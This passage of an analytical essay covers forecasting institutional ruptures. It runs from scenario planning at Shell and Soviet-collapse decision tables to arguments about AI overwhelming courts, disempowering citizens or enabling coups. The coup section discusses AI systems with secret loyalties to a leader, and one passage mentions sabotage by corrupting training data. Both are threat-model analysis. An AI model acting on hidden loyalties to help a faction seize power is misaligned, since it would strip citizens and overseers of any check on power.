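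At 2 per cent a year, the cumulative chance of a rupture takes just over five years to pass 10 per cent, so a precaution that wears out sooner is not worth buying at this price. Plans and training can last that long if someone keeps them up to date, but most stored food cannot.

Knowing more about the future would still be valuable. With an 18 per cent chance of rupture, the expected cost is 3.6 for a government that never prepares and 2.8 for one that prepares at once. A government that knew in advance whether the rupture was coming would spend the 1 only when necessary, which would lower the expected cost to 2.0. In this example, acting on rough odds saves 0.8 compared with never preparing, half of the 1.6 that perfect foresight would save.

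### Scenario planning at Shell

To make this calculation, a government has to know what it is preparing for, and scenario planning is a way of working that out. A *scenario* is a description of a possible future, with or without a probability, that is used for planning. Herman Kahn developed the method at the RAND Corporation, a research institute founded for the US Air Force, because nobody had experience of nuclear war to learn from. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell later adopted it. *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023) traces Shell's version to a planning activity that the company began in 1965. The method became famous because Shell seemed to have foreseen the 1973 crisis.

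In a common version of scenario planning, planners start with a decision they have to make and choose the two uncertainties that matter most to it. They combine the extremes of each to get four possible worlds. For each world, they work backwards to a believable story of how it came about, then ask how their plan would do there.

In the early 1980s Shell had to decide what to do about Troll, a huge and expensive gas field off Norway. The gas would compete in Western Europe with cheap Soviet gas, which governments were limiting for security reasons. If the Cold War ended, they might lift the limit and the price would fall. Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team at the time, describes in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) how the team wrote two Soviet scenarios in 1983. In "Incrementalism" little changed. In "The Greening of Russia" economic failure led to reform and an opening to the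 West. Schwartz says the team named the rise of Gorbachev, then little known abroad, as a sign of this second scenario.

That was impressive two years before Gorbachev took office, though Jerry Hough also expected a generation of reformers. In Schwartz's account, however, "The Greening of Russia" led to a more open Soviet Union, not to its breakup into fifteen states. The team gave no probability, and because it had one scenario for change and another for continuity, it was likely to look right about something. Schwartz also published his account after the Berlin Wall had fallen, when he was selling scenario planning as a consultant. Still, the scenario was good enough for Shell, which needed to know whether its gas field would make money if the Cold War eased.

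Shell's later record in Russia is mixed. *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment* (Vecchiato, 2019) examines the company's ventures there from 1994 to 2016 and finds that its scenarios missed some major events but foresaw the growing importance of gas. Scenarios can also serve as advocacy. Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* argues that Shell used them to answer claims that the world was running out of oil, by picturing a future oil market full of innovation. Readers of a company's published scenarios should therefore ask what the company wants people to expect.

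### Plans that do tolerably well in most futures

Four scenarios may require four different plans, and a government can usually afford only one. Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, is a method for finding a plan that does tolerably well in nearly all the scenarios. Lempert (2025) argues in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that relying on predictions can be dangerous for problems like climate change, and that analysts should try to improve decisions instead.

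The analysts and decision-makers first agree on the aims, the available actions and what nobody knows. The analysts then use a computer model to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. Finally, they change the plan to cope with those conditions, often by adding a signpost to watch for and a step to take if it appears, and test it again.

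One way to compare plans is by *regret*, which is how much worse a plan turns out in a given future than the best available plan would have. The table applies this to the American choice in 1989, using invented losses and three futures instead of thousands.

| Plan | Reform succeeds | Hard-liners win | Union breaks up | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support Gorbachev only | 0 | 10 | 20 | 12 |
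| Switch support to the republics | 8 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Support Gorbachev, but meet his rivals and plan for the weapons | 2 | 11 | 10 | 2 |

Supporting Gorbachev alone has a largest regret of 12, because it loses 20 in a break-up, while switching to the republics would have lost 8. The third plan is never more than 2 worse than the best plan, though it is not the best in any future. It is also roughly what Gates was recommending in 1990.

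This comparison ignores probabilities, so it would favour the third plan even if the chance of a break-up were one in a million, and not every precaution is worth taking against so small a risk. Compared with supporting Gorbachev alone, the third plan loses at most 2 more if the union survives and saves 10 if it breaks up, so it is clearly better if the chance of a break-up is above one in six. Analysts who use the method often report how likely a future would have to be to change the choice of plan. Decision-makers then only have to judge whether the real chance is above or below that figure, as in the break-even calculation.

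A bigger difficulty is that nobody has a model of how a superpower falls apart comparable to economists' theory of how technologies spread. Even with that theory, projections can vary widely. In 2000 David Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes with subsidies for new technology across 1,611 simulated futures. All of these reproduced the economic record since 1950, yet their emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten. For political ruptures, the losses in a table like the one above are guesses, and running thousands of futures would not make them more reliable.

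### Attaching forecasts to scenarios

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock (2020) propose a way to find out which scenario is coming true. In 2020, RAND researchers described four possible Chinas in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Scoblic and Tetlock point out that a government needs to know which future is most likely, so such a wide range gives it little help. Forecasters can give probabilities, but mainly for narrow questions about the near future.

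Their solution is to give each scenario a cluster of short-range questions. Analysts ask what would probably happen in the next year or two if events were heading towards that scenario, and turn the answers into questions that forecasters can score. Each question must be precise enough for a clairvoyant to answer without asking what it meant. For example, analysts would ask "Will China control the island of Itu Aba on 31 December 2020?" rather than "Will China threaten American interests?" If most of the forecasts in a cluster move the same way, the government has a reason to adjust its plans.

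For example, suppose that in early 1988 analysts give a 60 per cent chance to a scenario in which the Soviet Union muddles through, 20 per cent to a crackdown and 20 per cent to disintegration. They ask whether any republic will declare independence by the end of 1990. They think this has a 5 per cent chance if the country is muddling through, 20 per cent if it is heading for a crackdown and 60 per cent if it is disintegrating. The overall chance of a declaration is then

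0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.19.

If a republic does declare independence, the chance of disintegration rises to 0.12/0.19, or 63 per cent. If none does, it falls to 0.08/0.81, or about 10 per cent. But the analysts can learn something before either happens. Suppose that Estonia's declaration of sovereignty in November 1988 leads forecasters to raise their probability from 19 to 50 per cent. The chance of disintegration should then rise from 20 per cent to

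0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.10 ≈ 0.37.

Scoblic and Tetlock see this as the main advantage over the lists of warning signs that intelligence agencies have used since the 1960s, from which analysts learn nothing until a sign appears.

Good questions are hard to choose. For the triumphant scenario, Scoblic and Tetlock also suggested asking whether China's economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023. It grew by about 5 per cent, but almost nobody had expected 10, so analysts learned very little from the answer. Another question was when China's state television network would have a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America. In March 2025 the American government took most of Voice of America off the air, so the answer may now depend more on Washington than on China's rise. Using a cluster of varied questions limits the harm from one bad question.

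*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) similarly links crowd forecasts from Foretell, a public forecasting project, to scenarios for the world in 2025.

Signposts also let a government spread out its spending. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) recommends combining scenarios with *real options*, an approach that treats a small first investment as buying the right to make a larger one later. In the earlier example, the government could spend 0.2 now on plans and the remaining 0.8 only if a signpost appears. Suppose the signpost appears in time before 15 of every 18 ruptures, and also in 15 of every 82 decades without a rupture.

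| Policy | Expected cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Never prepare | 0.18 × 20 = 3.6 |
| Prepare fully now | 1 + 0.18 × 10 = 2.8 |
| Plan now, finish if the signpost appears | 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.03 × 20 = 2.5 |
| Know in advance whether a rupture will come | 0.18 × 11 = 2.0 |

Waiting for the signpost is the cheapest of the three policies a real government could follow, but it works only if the government can finish preparing between the signpost and the rupture. There was time to do so in the Soviet case, where almost three years passed between Estonia's declaration of sovereignty and the coup, but Syria's government fell eleven days after the rebels attacked.

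### The costs and risks of preparing

Preparation does not require a date, but it still depends on a forecast of what will go wrong. American officials feared stray nuclear weapons and put their effort there, which did little for the Russian men who died in their fifties. Even the nuclear effort depended on a judgement about who would be dangerous later. The Wisconsin Project's *The Soviet Nuclear Breakup* warned that sending every weapon to Russia would increase its military dominance, and noted that some Ukrainians saw the weapons as a last guarantee of independence. Ukraine gave them up in return for assurances about its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Keeping the weapons would also have been risky, since Moscow held the launch codes and Ukraine badly needed Western aid. But Western planners had prepared for a weak Russia and given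 much less thought to one that recovered.

Money is limited too. If a government faces 20 possible disasters like the one in the example, each with a 1 per cent chance over ten years, preparing for all of them costs 20 and saves an expected 2. Planning from scenarios without probabilities can therefore be expensive. Scoblic and Tetlock cite an estimate that the United States spends $1.25 trillion a year on national security, yet the country was still unprepared for COVID-19. Preparations that suit several disasters are a better investment. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the teams and contracts of the Nunn-Lugar programme, which Congress created for the Soviet arsenal, later helped to destroy chemical weapons from Albania, Libya and Syria.

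Visible preparation can also bring about the event it is meant to guard against. Bush believed that moving from Gorbachev to Yeltsin would have provoked a much harsher crackdown. In the example, preparing is still worthwhile if it raises the chance of a rupture from 18 per cent to 25, because the expected loss is then 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.5, compared with 3.6 without preparation. Above 26 per cent, the government would do better not to prepare. Openly planning for a country's dissolution might raise the chance that far, though meeting an opposition leader might well not.

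Other people can also exploit the fear of a rupture. In 1991 Gorbachev warned that without Western aid the Soviet nuclear arsenal could fall into chaos. The National Interest's *Warheads and Soviet Chaos* called such warnings disingenuous attempts to get money. Spring (1991), in *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?*, complained that Bush and German chancellor Helmut Kohl were using nuclear fears to justify preserving some central authority in Moscow. Both critics had a point, but the danger to the weapons was real. Nunn and Lugar dealt with it by paying for specific work on the weapons instead of supporting a government.

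The White House avoided provoking anyone in 1989 by keeping its planning group secret. But secrecy made it harder to involve anyone outside the executive branch, and Congress could not fund a plan it did not know about.

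## How AI could break institutions abruptly

In 1989 US officials knew which state they were planning for and roughly what would go wrong if it broke up. Writers who expect AI to break institutions have much less information. Some think AI will leave governments unable to govern, while others think it will make them too powerful to remove. They also disagree about whether the change would be sudden or take decades.

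### Courts and agencies that cannot keep up

Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argued in his essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023) that institutions will break down early and fairly rapidly. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea of transaction costs, the costs of finding partners, bargaining with them and checking that they keep their promises. Companies do for themselves what would be too expensive to arrange by contract, and governments run courts and safety inspections for similar reasons. If AI makes bargaining and checking much cheaper, private services can replace much of government. He adds that AI spreads faster in companies than in public agencies, and that constitutional rights stop liberal governments from using the most intrusive tools. He concludes that liberal governments will weaken relative to everyone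 else.

Some of Hammond's evidence points against his conclusion. He cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the spread of railways and the telegraph across the United States between 1817 and 1905. The federal bureaucracy grew as it became easier for Washington to monitor its distant officials. Hammond accepts that AI could have the same effect, so his conclusion depends mainly on governments adopting it too late.

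A later part of *AI and Leviathan* imagines what would happen if the American government hardly changed. Between 2032 and 2035, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and regulators are flooded with requests, much as a website is in a "denial of service" attack. Tax revenue falls as income moves from wages to capital and AI accountants complicate everyone's returns. People turn to private arbitration, private schools and private security. After 2040 the United States is close to a failed state, with some well-run cities scattered across it. Hammond calls this informed speculation and gives no count of AI-assisted lawsuits. Because his court crisis doesn't begin until 2032, courts that still cope in 2026 are not evidence against it.

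A steady rise in filings could jam a court quite quickly. Suppose a court can decide 1,000 cases a month and receives 900, and AI makes filings grow by 2 per cent a month. If its capacity stays the same, the court keeps up for about half a year. The table shows how long a new case would wait after that.

| Growth in the court's capacity | Wait after one year | After two years | After three years |
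|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 weeks | 4 months | 12 months |
| 1% a month | Less than a day | 1 month | 3 months |
| 2% a month | None | None | None |

The result depends on how far apart the two growth rates are, and Hammond assumes the gap will be large. Courts can narrow it by using AI themselves or by charging more to file a case.

A court backlog is not an institutional rupture. India's courts have more than 50 million pending cases, but the Indian government still holds elections and commands its army.

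In 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, America's Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal "net neutrality", the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, including 7.7 million from a single college student. The fake comments made the consultation useless as a guide to public opinion, but the commission repealed the rules as planned and kept its authority. AI can now write millions of comments that are all different, which would be harder to filter out.

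Hammond's main real-world example of private services displacing a regulator is the rise of taxi apps such as Uber. He says that taxis' share of trips in markets like New York fell from about 90 per cent to 10 per cent in five years, and that the apps' rating systems took over from the public commission. But New York's taxi commission still licenses the apps' drivers, and in 2018 the city limited the number of cars and the commission set a minimum rate of pay.

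Hammond goes further in *Ninety-five theses on AI*, arguing that even in the best case, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, is likely to lead to state collapse or a change of regime. His evidence is that farming, printing and industrialisation all brought changes of regime.

That comparison proves little, because those transitions took so long. At the average rate for 1955 to 2003, 1.9 per cent a year, a country has an 85 per cent chance of at least one episode of instability in a century, whatever happens to its technology. By Hammond's account, Europe settled down again with the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, about two centuries after Gutenberg's press. Britain industrialised first and kept its monarchy and Parliament. Hammond told the Center for Humane Technology that people should by default expect AI to change institutions as much as earlier technologies did.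 That is a reasonable expectation about the size of the change, but it doesn't cover the speed.

*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) argues that writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any mental task, treat it as a magic solvent for human institutions. This criticism is fair to the last stages of Hammond's scenario, but it applies less to his account of flooded courts, where he at least explains what would fail and why.

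### States that become too weak or too strong

Hammond later co-wrote a more balanced paper, *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), which borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In this view, people are free only where the state is strong enough to protect them but not too strong for them to resist. A country stays in the corridor as long as state and society gain power at about the same rate.

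AI could make a government either too strong or too weak. Governments can only regulate what they can observe, and AI could let them analyse every camera feed as it comes in. But citizens and companies could use AI to create false identities, or financial arrangements too complicated for officials to follow. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might do more than any government agency could track.

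The paper gives a small example of what an all-seeing state might be like. In 2022 American regulators made Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The software had learned this from human drivers, who often do it. Police rarely punish people for it, but regulators could see that the software did it everywhere. Many laws are tolerable only because officials overlook minor breaches, so enforcing all of them this strictly would be oppressive.

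Bullock and colleagues also report some evidence that agencies adapt slowly. One government used a system to detect fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that firms it had flagged did not exist. But the tax department had no clear procedure for acting on the results, so it followed up slowly and inconsistently. This supports Hammond's premise, although the result was a missed opportunity rather than a breakdown. American federal agencies, meanwhile, are adopting AI. They have listed more than 1,000 uses since 2023, mostly for processing data and supporting human decisions.

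The corridor argument's main weakness is that almost any outcome fits it. AI could push a country out of the corridor by either strengthening or weakening the state, and if the country stays in, proponents can say its institutions adapted. The argument also gives no reason to expect a country to leave quickly.

### Gradual decline, with or without a sudden end

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over institutions without a sudden break. It claims that states and markets serve people fairly well mainly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Voting and consumer choice also help, but would lose much of their force without that need. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to workers. If AI did most of the work, a government could live off taxes on AI profits, much as some governments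 live off oil, and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. AI could also help the police stop protests before they had any effect. Even if elections continued, they would decide very little.

This would not be an institutional rupture, because officials and machines would still follow orders from the top. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they depended on people. They think AI could end that dependence. If they are right, the long-term danger is that bad institutions will no longer collapse.

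The most doubtful premise in this argument is that governments listen to citizens mainly because they need citizens' work and taxes. Norway and Saudi Arabia have both earned enormous sums from oil. Saudi Arabia has never been a democracy, but Norway was one before it found oil and still is, which suggests that established institutions can survive a large income that does not come from citizens. The test is imperfect because Norway still needs its workers and taxes them heavily.

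Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how the preconditions for a sudden collapse could build up slowly. Smaller harms from AI accumulate and weaken society until a modest shock triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her scenario, set in 2040, fake videos and propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

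This is close to what happened to the Soviet economy and party, which declined for decades before they collapsed within a few years. But Kasirzadeh's argument depends on a critical threshold, and she leaves locating it to other research. She compares the build-up of harms to climate change. Climate scientists can measure greenhouse gases and temperature, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much more strain a society can take. Temporary recoveries also fit her model, so it would be hard to show before a collapse that she was wrong.

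Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts leave out resistance. In them, each harm makes the next worse, and hardly anyone fights back effectively. He expects people who live off the AI industry to clash with those who have lost work or independence to it. He also expects the results to differ between countries, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's government controls both companies and public debate more tightly.

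Jedlička thinks the sharpest break could come before the most powerful AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity", an abrupt change in society caused by the expectation that such AI is near, and compares it to a bank run. If enough people and governments acted on their fears, they could redirect or stop AI development, and the forecast that frightened them would be wrong.

The early signs of resistance he cites include the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, hunger strikes, and attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data. But he judges the protests still too small to halt the spread of AI. His historical examples are not very encouraging for resisters either. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. The government sent in thousands of soldiers and hanged some of the machine-breakers, and the machines spread anyway. People will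 probably resist AI, but they may not change the outcome.

Jedlička acknowledges that he has not worked out when each form of resistance would be decisive. He also says gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before a revolt that seemed to come without warning. His view is therefore closer to that of Kulveit and colleagues than his criticism suggests. They mainly disagree about whether people would revolt while the police and army were still made up of humans.

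### Whether AI will spread slowly enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions will have time to adapt to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies slowly, and they expect its largest effects to take decades. Jotwell, a law review site, explains their reasoning with a legal example. A new language model is an invention, and a research tool for lawyers built on it is an innovation. Legal work doesn't change very much until the last stage, diffusion, when law firms adopt the tool widely.

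The argument is about adoption, so a single new model can hardly confirm or refute it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticised readers who had come round to their view out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 model. By the same reasoning, an impressive model does not prove them wrong. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, agrees that AI spreads slowly in fields where safety is critical, but argues that it could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Even if true, this does not show that institutions will run out of time.

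The view is weakest where people outside an institution can overload it. A court may need ten years to change how it handles cases, but someone who wants to sue can use a chatbot today. Hammond could therefore accept most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow organisations and still expect trouble, because slow courts and quick litigants are the combination in the first row of the table. An institution that changes slowly can also collapse suddenly, as the Soviet Union did.

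### Testing the Soviet comparison

Hammond lists the break-up of the Soviet Union among cases in which a government had outgrown its best size. Size cannot explain the timing, because Soviet borders had hardly changed since 1945. It is more useful to consider how AI would affect each mechanism of the collapse separately.

The Soviet republics already had borders and parliaments, so officials who deserted Moscow could serve a republic's government instead. Hammond's private cities and security companies have no recognised territory and no army. American states are better equipped, with elected governments and their own police, but they have no right to secede. A shift to private services would therefore be more likely to reduce the federal government's role than to break up the country.

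The republics also withheld money from Moscow. Hammond expects AI to reduce tax revenue, while Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to get ample revenue from AI profits. Both expect income to move from workers to the owners of AI, so they differ mainly on whether governments will manage to tax those owners.

Reform helped trigger the Soviet collapse because Gorbachev weakened the party before anything else could hold the country together. In *Ninety-five theses on AI*, Hammond wants rapid reform of the American civil service and of how agencies work, and says Congress would have to pass laws at a rate not seen since Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. Gorbachev's experience is a warning against doing this carelessly. But American agencies get their authority from laws and elections, not from a single party, so a failed reform would probably do less damage. According to Forethought, Hammond's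 model for government in an age of AGI is Estonia, which offers most public services online. Estonia built this system after it left the Soviet Union, so it is an example of recovery from a rupture rather than of an old state avoiding one through reform.

AI could either expose hidden opposition or suppress it. Social media helped the protesters of 2011 find one another, and AI could make organising even easier. But Hammond notes that China's rulers studied those uprisings and responded with more internet surveillance. In Kuran's model, someone who strongly dislikes the government, with a private preference of 0.9, joins the opposition once 20 per cent of others have. If surveillance raises the extra advantage of loyalty from 0.2 to 0.6, that threshold rises to 40 per cent. Governments might also use AI to find the few people who would protest alone, without whom a cascade cannot start.

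None of this would make the government more popular. Opposition could keep growing unseen, and the regime would depend on its surveillance continuing to work. If the surveillance failed, through a cyberattack or a split among the leaders, protest would become safer for everyone at once, as it did in Leipzig when the police let the march pass. AI may therefore make cascades rarer but larger.

More communist governments fell because officials and soldiers deserted them than because of crowds, and desertion is what AI could change the most. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers into parliament. The soldiers did not drag the members out, and within hours 190 members voted to end martial law. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if their owners can control them, do not take bribes, build up their own power or refuse orders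 out of conscience.

AI could also make obedience all-or-nothing. Suppose that an order fails if more than 30 of 100 officers refuse it. If each officer independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, the order fails less than 1 per cent of the time. If the chance is 40 per cent, it fails more than 97 per cent of the time. But 100 copies of one AI model would probably all obey or all refuse, so the order would fail about 20 per cent of the time in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. Replacing the officers with AI would therefore make an unpopular ruler much safer, but it would expose a popular government to a risk of mass refusal that it barely faced before. Real officers influence one another, so the difference would be smaller in practice.

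Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied this reasoning to seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and AI could replace those people. They worry about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group that alone controls the most capable AI. The Soviet plotters of 1991 might well have won if the KGB's special forces had been machines that carried out every order. A coup like this would be a rupture for a democracy, and citizens could hardly reverse it. The argument assumes that armies will trust AI with weapons and that rivals will not have equally good systems, both of which could easily be wrong. Qureshi reports that Hadshar also thinks a small elite could gain extreme power without any coup, by using AI to work around checks and balances that developed at human speed.

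A regime could be in more danger in the years before AI replaces its officials than it was earlier or would be afterwards. The Soviet official in the earlier example, whose career was worth 120, obeyed as long as she put Moscow's chance of keeping control above 37 per cent. If she expected a machine to take her job in a few years, so that her career was worth only 60, she would obey only if she put that chance above 48 per cent. A government that announced it would automate its officials and soldiers would give them a reason to desert while it still needed them.

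## What can be forecast about an AI-driven rupture

Forecasting that AI will break an institution requires predicting both AI's capabilities and a human response that destroys the institution's authority. Forecasters have been predicting AI's capabilities for long enough to show how those predictions go wrong, but they have hardly any record of predicting its effects on institutions. This limits what anyone can say about the date of an AI-driven rupture, its hazard, the response to a trigger or the aftermath.

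### Forecasts of what AI can do

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks back at a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which now have answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and the specialists 8.6 per cent. For that result and three benchmark scores, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists 24.6 per cent.

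The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. The forecasters therefore underestimated software and overestimated equipment that someone had to build and pay for. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

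That rule fails when the trend changes, as it did in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. The best score in September 2024 was about 137, so the old rate would have predicted 147 by June 2026. The best model at that point scored 162. Scores have since moved ahead of the new trend too. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief*, about half a year ahead of the 14-point line.

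The speed-up in AI capabilities progress is hard to date, even in hindsight. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The speed-up was probably real, since Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of it in three of four measures. But a forecaster in the summer of 2024 would have had very little data showing it.

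Forecasts one year ahead have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 people, most of whom had worked or studied in AI, with what happened by the end of the year.

| Question | Level when they answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
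| Hacking contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Of the five benchmark forecasts, those for research tasks and mathematics were almost exactly right, and only the one for hacking was far off. Half of the forecasters expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. They predicted 2025 about as well as those who thought it would take longer, so a good record over one year is little help in choosing between long-range forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, too, people's accuracy on the early questions was unrelated to how likely they thought human extinction was.

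### The date

Long-range dates are much less reliable. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a standing panel when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a reasonable cost. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2039 and the same chance that it would happen after 2065.

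The same panel also forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The limit was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model that could manage 3 hours and 6 minutes.

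Forecasters who follow the subject closely also change their minds a good deal. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* reports that several researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their forecast dates for AGI later during 2025, and two of them then moved theirs earlier in 2026. Revising a forecast is sensible when the evidence changes, but a government could not have built a ten-year plan around any of these dates.

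The panel's forecasts about mathematics show how much can depend on the wording of a question. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In 2025 the panel's experts and superforecasters both put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of them by 2030 at about 20 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) puts the chance at 60 per cent by 2040.

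On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day.

Yet the panel's question could still resolve as "no" in 2030. It requires the Clay institute to accept the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication in a suitable outlet. Acceptance took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the problems that people had solved earlier. AI proved the theorem much sooner than most of the panel expected, but the institute may take longer to recognise the proof than they allowed.

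### How few forecasts cover institutions

None of the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament was about unrest, jobs, or whether courts and tax offices still worked. Apart from some questions about the risk levels OpenAI assigns to its own models, only the last two rows of the table for the 2025 survey dealt with the world outside the laboratories. The forecasters expected about half the revenue and three times the public concern that followed. These errors went in opposite directions, so assuming that AI affects society faster, or more slowly, than experts think would not have corrected both.

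Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench's automatic questions cover armed conflict and the economy. But these questions are about what a number will be on a certain date, not whether AI changed it. Bright Line Watch publishes forecasts of American political events and keeps the resolved questions visible. It also adjusts its experts' answers for pessimism, which suggests they have tended to expect more political trouble than occurred. Forecasts of rupture may be too pessimistic in the same way, though the events Bright Line Watch covers don't test AI's effects.

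The most relevant employment forecasts are too new to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked its panel what share of new staff at the leading technology companies would be junior in 2026, 2030 and 2040. Even the 2026 forecasts can't be scored until the end of that year. A fall in the share would also be hard to attribute to AI, because companies hire fewer junior staff in a recession too.

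Better forecasts of AI capability would only partly reduce uncertainty about the risk of rupture. Suppose that the chance of some dangerous capability by 2030 is between 20 and 60 per cent, and that the chance of it causing a rupture, if it arrives, is between 1 and 25 per cent. The overall risk is then between 0.2 and 15 per cent. If forecasters learned that the chance of the capability was exactly 40 per cent, the overall risk would still be between 0.4 and 10 per cent.

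### The hazard, without past cases

Statistical models of regime breakdown are fitted to earlier breakdowns, and there is no agreed case of AI causing one. This absence is weak evidence that the hazard is low. If none of the ruptures since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 counts as AI-driven, the record covers four years and about 190 countries, or about 760 country-years, without a case. If each country-year were an independent test, a forecaster could be 95 per cent confident only that a country's annual hazard was below 0.4 per cent.

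The tests are not independent, however, because companies release the same models in most countries at about the same time. If a dangerous model would have harmed all these countries together, there have been only four tests, one a year. The forecaster could then be 95 per cent confident only that the hazard was below 53 per cent a year, a bound too loose to be useful. The effective number of tests must lie between four and the count that treats countries as independent, since countries differ in how much they rely on AI and in how strong their institutions are.

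*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the same reason for concern. If essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated. The paper doesn't put a probability on this. Suppose, though, that 50 governments each have a 2 per cent chance of collapse. If the risks are independent, one government will collapse on average and the rest can help it. If all 50 depend on the same system and would fail with it, there is a 98 per cent chance that none collapses and a 2 per cent chance that they all do, leaving none to help. In 1991 the United States could pay to secure Soviet weapons because its own institutions were working.

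The speed of AI progress is another problem. The Political Instability Task Force's model uses two-year-old data to make its forecasts. At its recent pace, Epoch's index of AI capabilities rises 28 points in two years, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A country's income or type of government rarely changes that much in two years, so past data on regimes may still show which countries are weak, but not how much strain AI will put on them.

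Makrehchi (2025) is more reassuring. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, he argues that societies eventually absorbed every earlier shock of this kind, from printing to nuclear weapons, and proposes five tests of whether AI is different. One is whether simple trends still predict AI's performance. Another is whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. The 2024 break in trend is slight evidence against his view on the first test, although a new and fairly steady trend soon followed.

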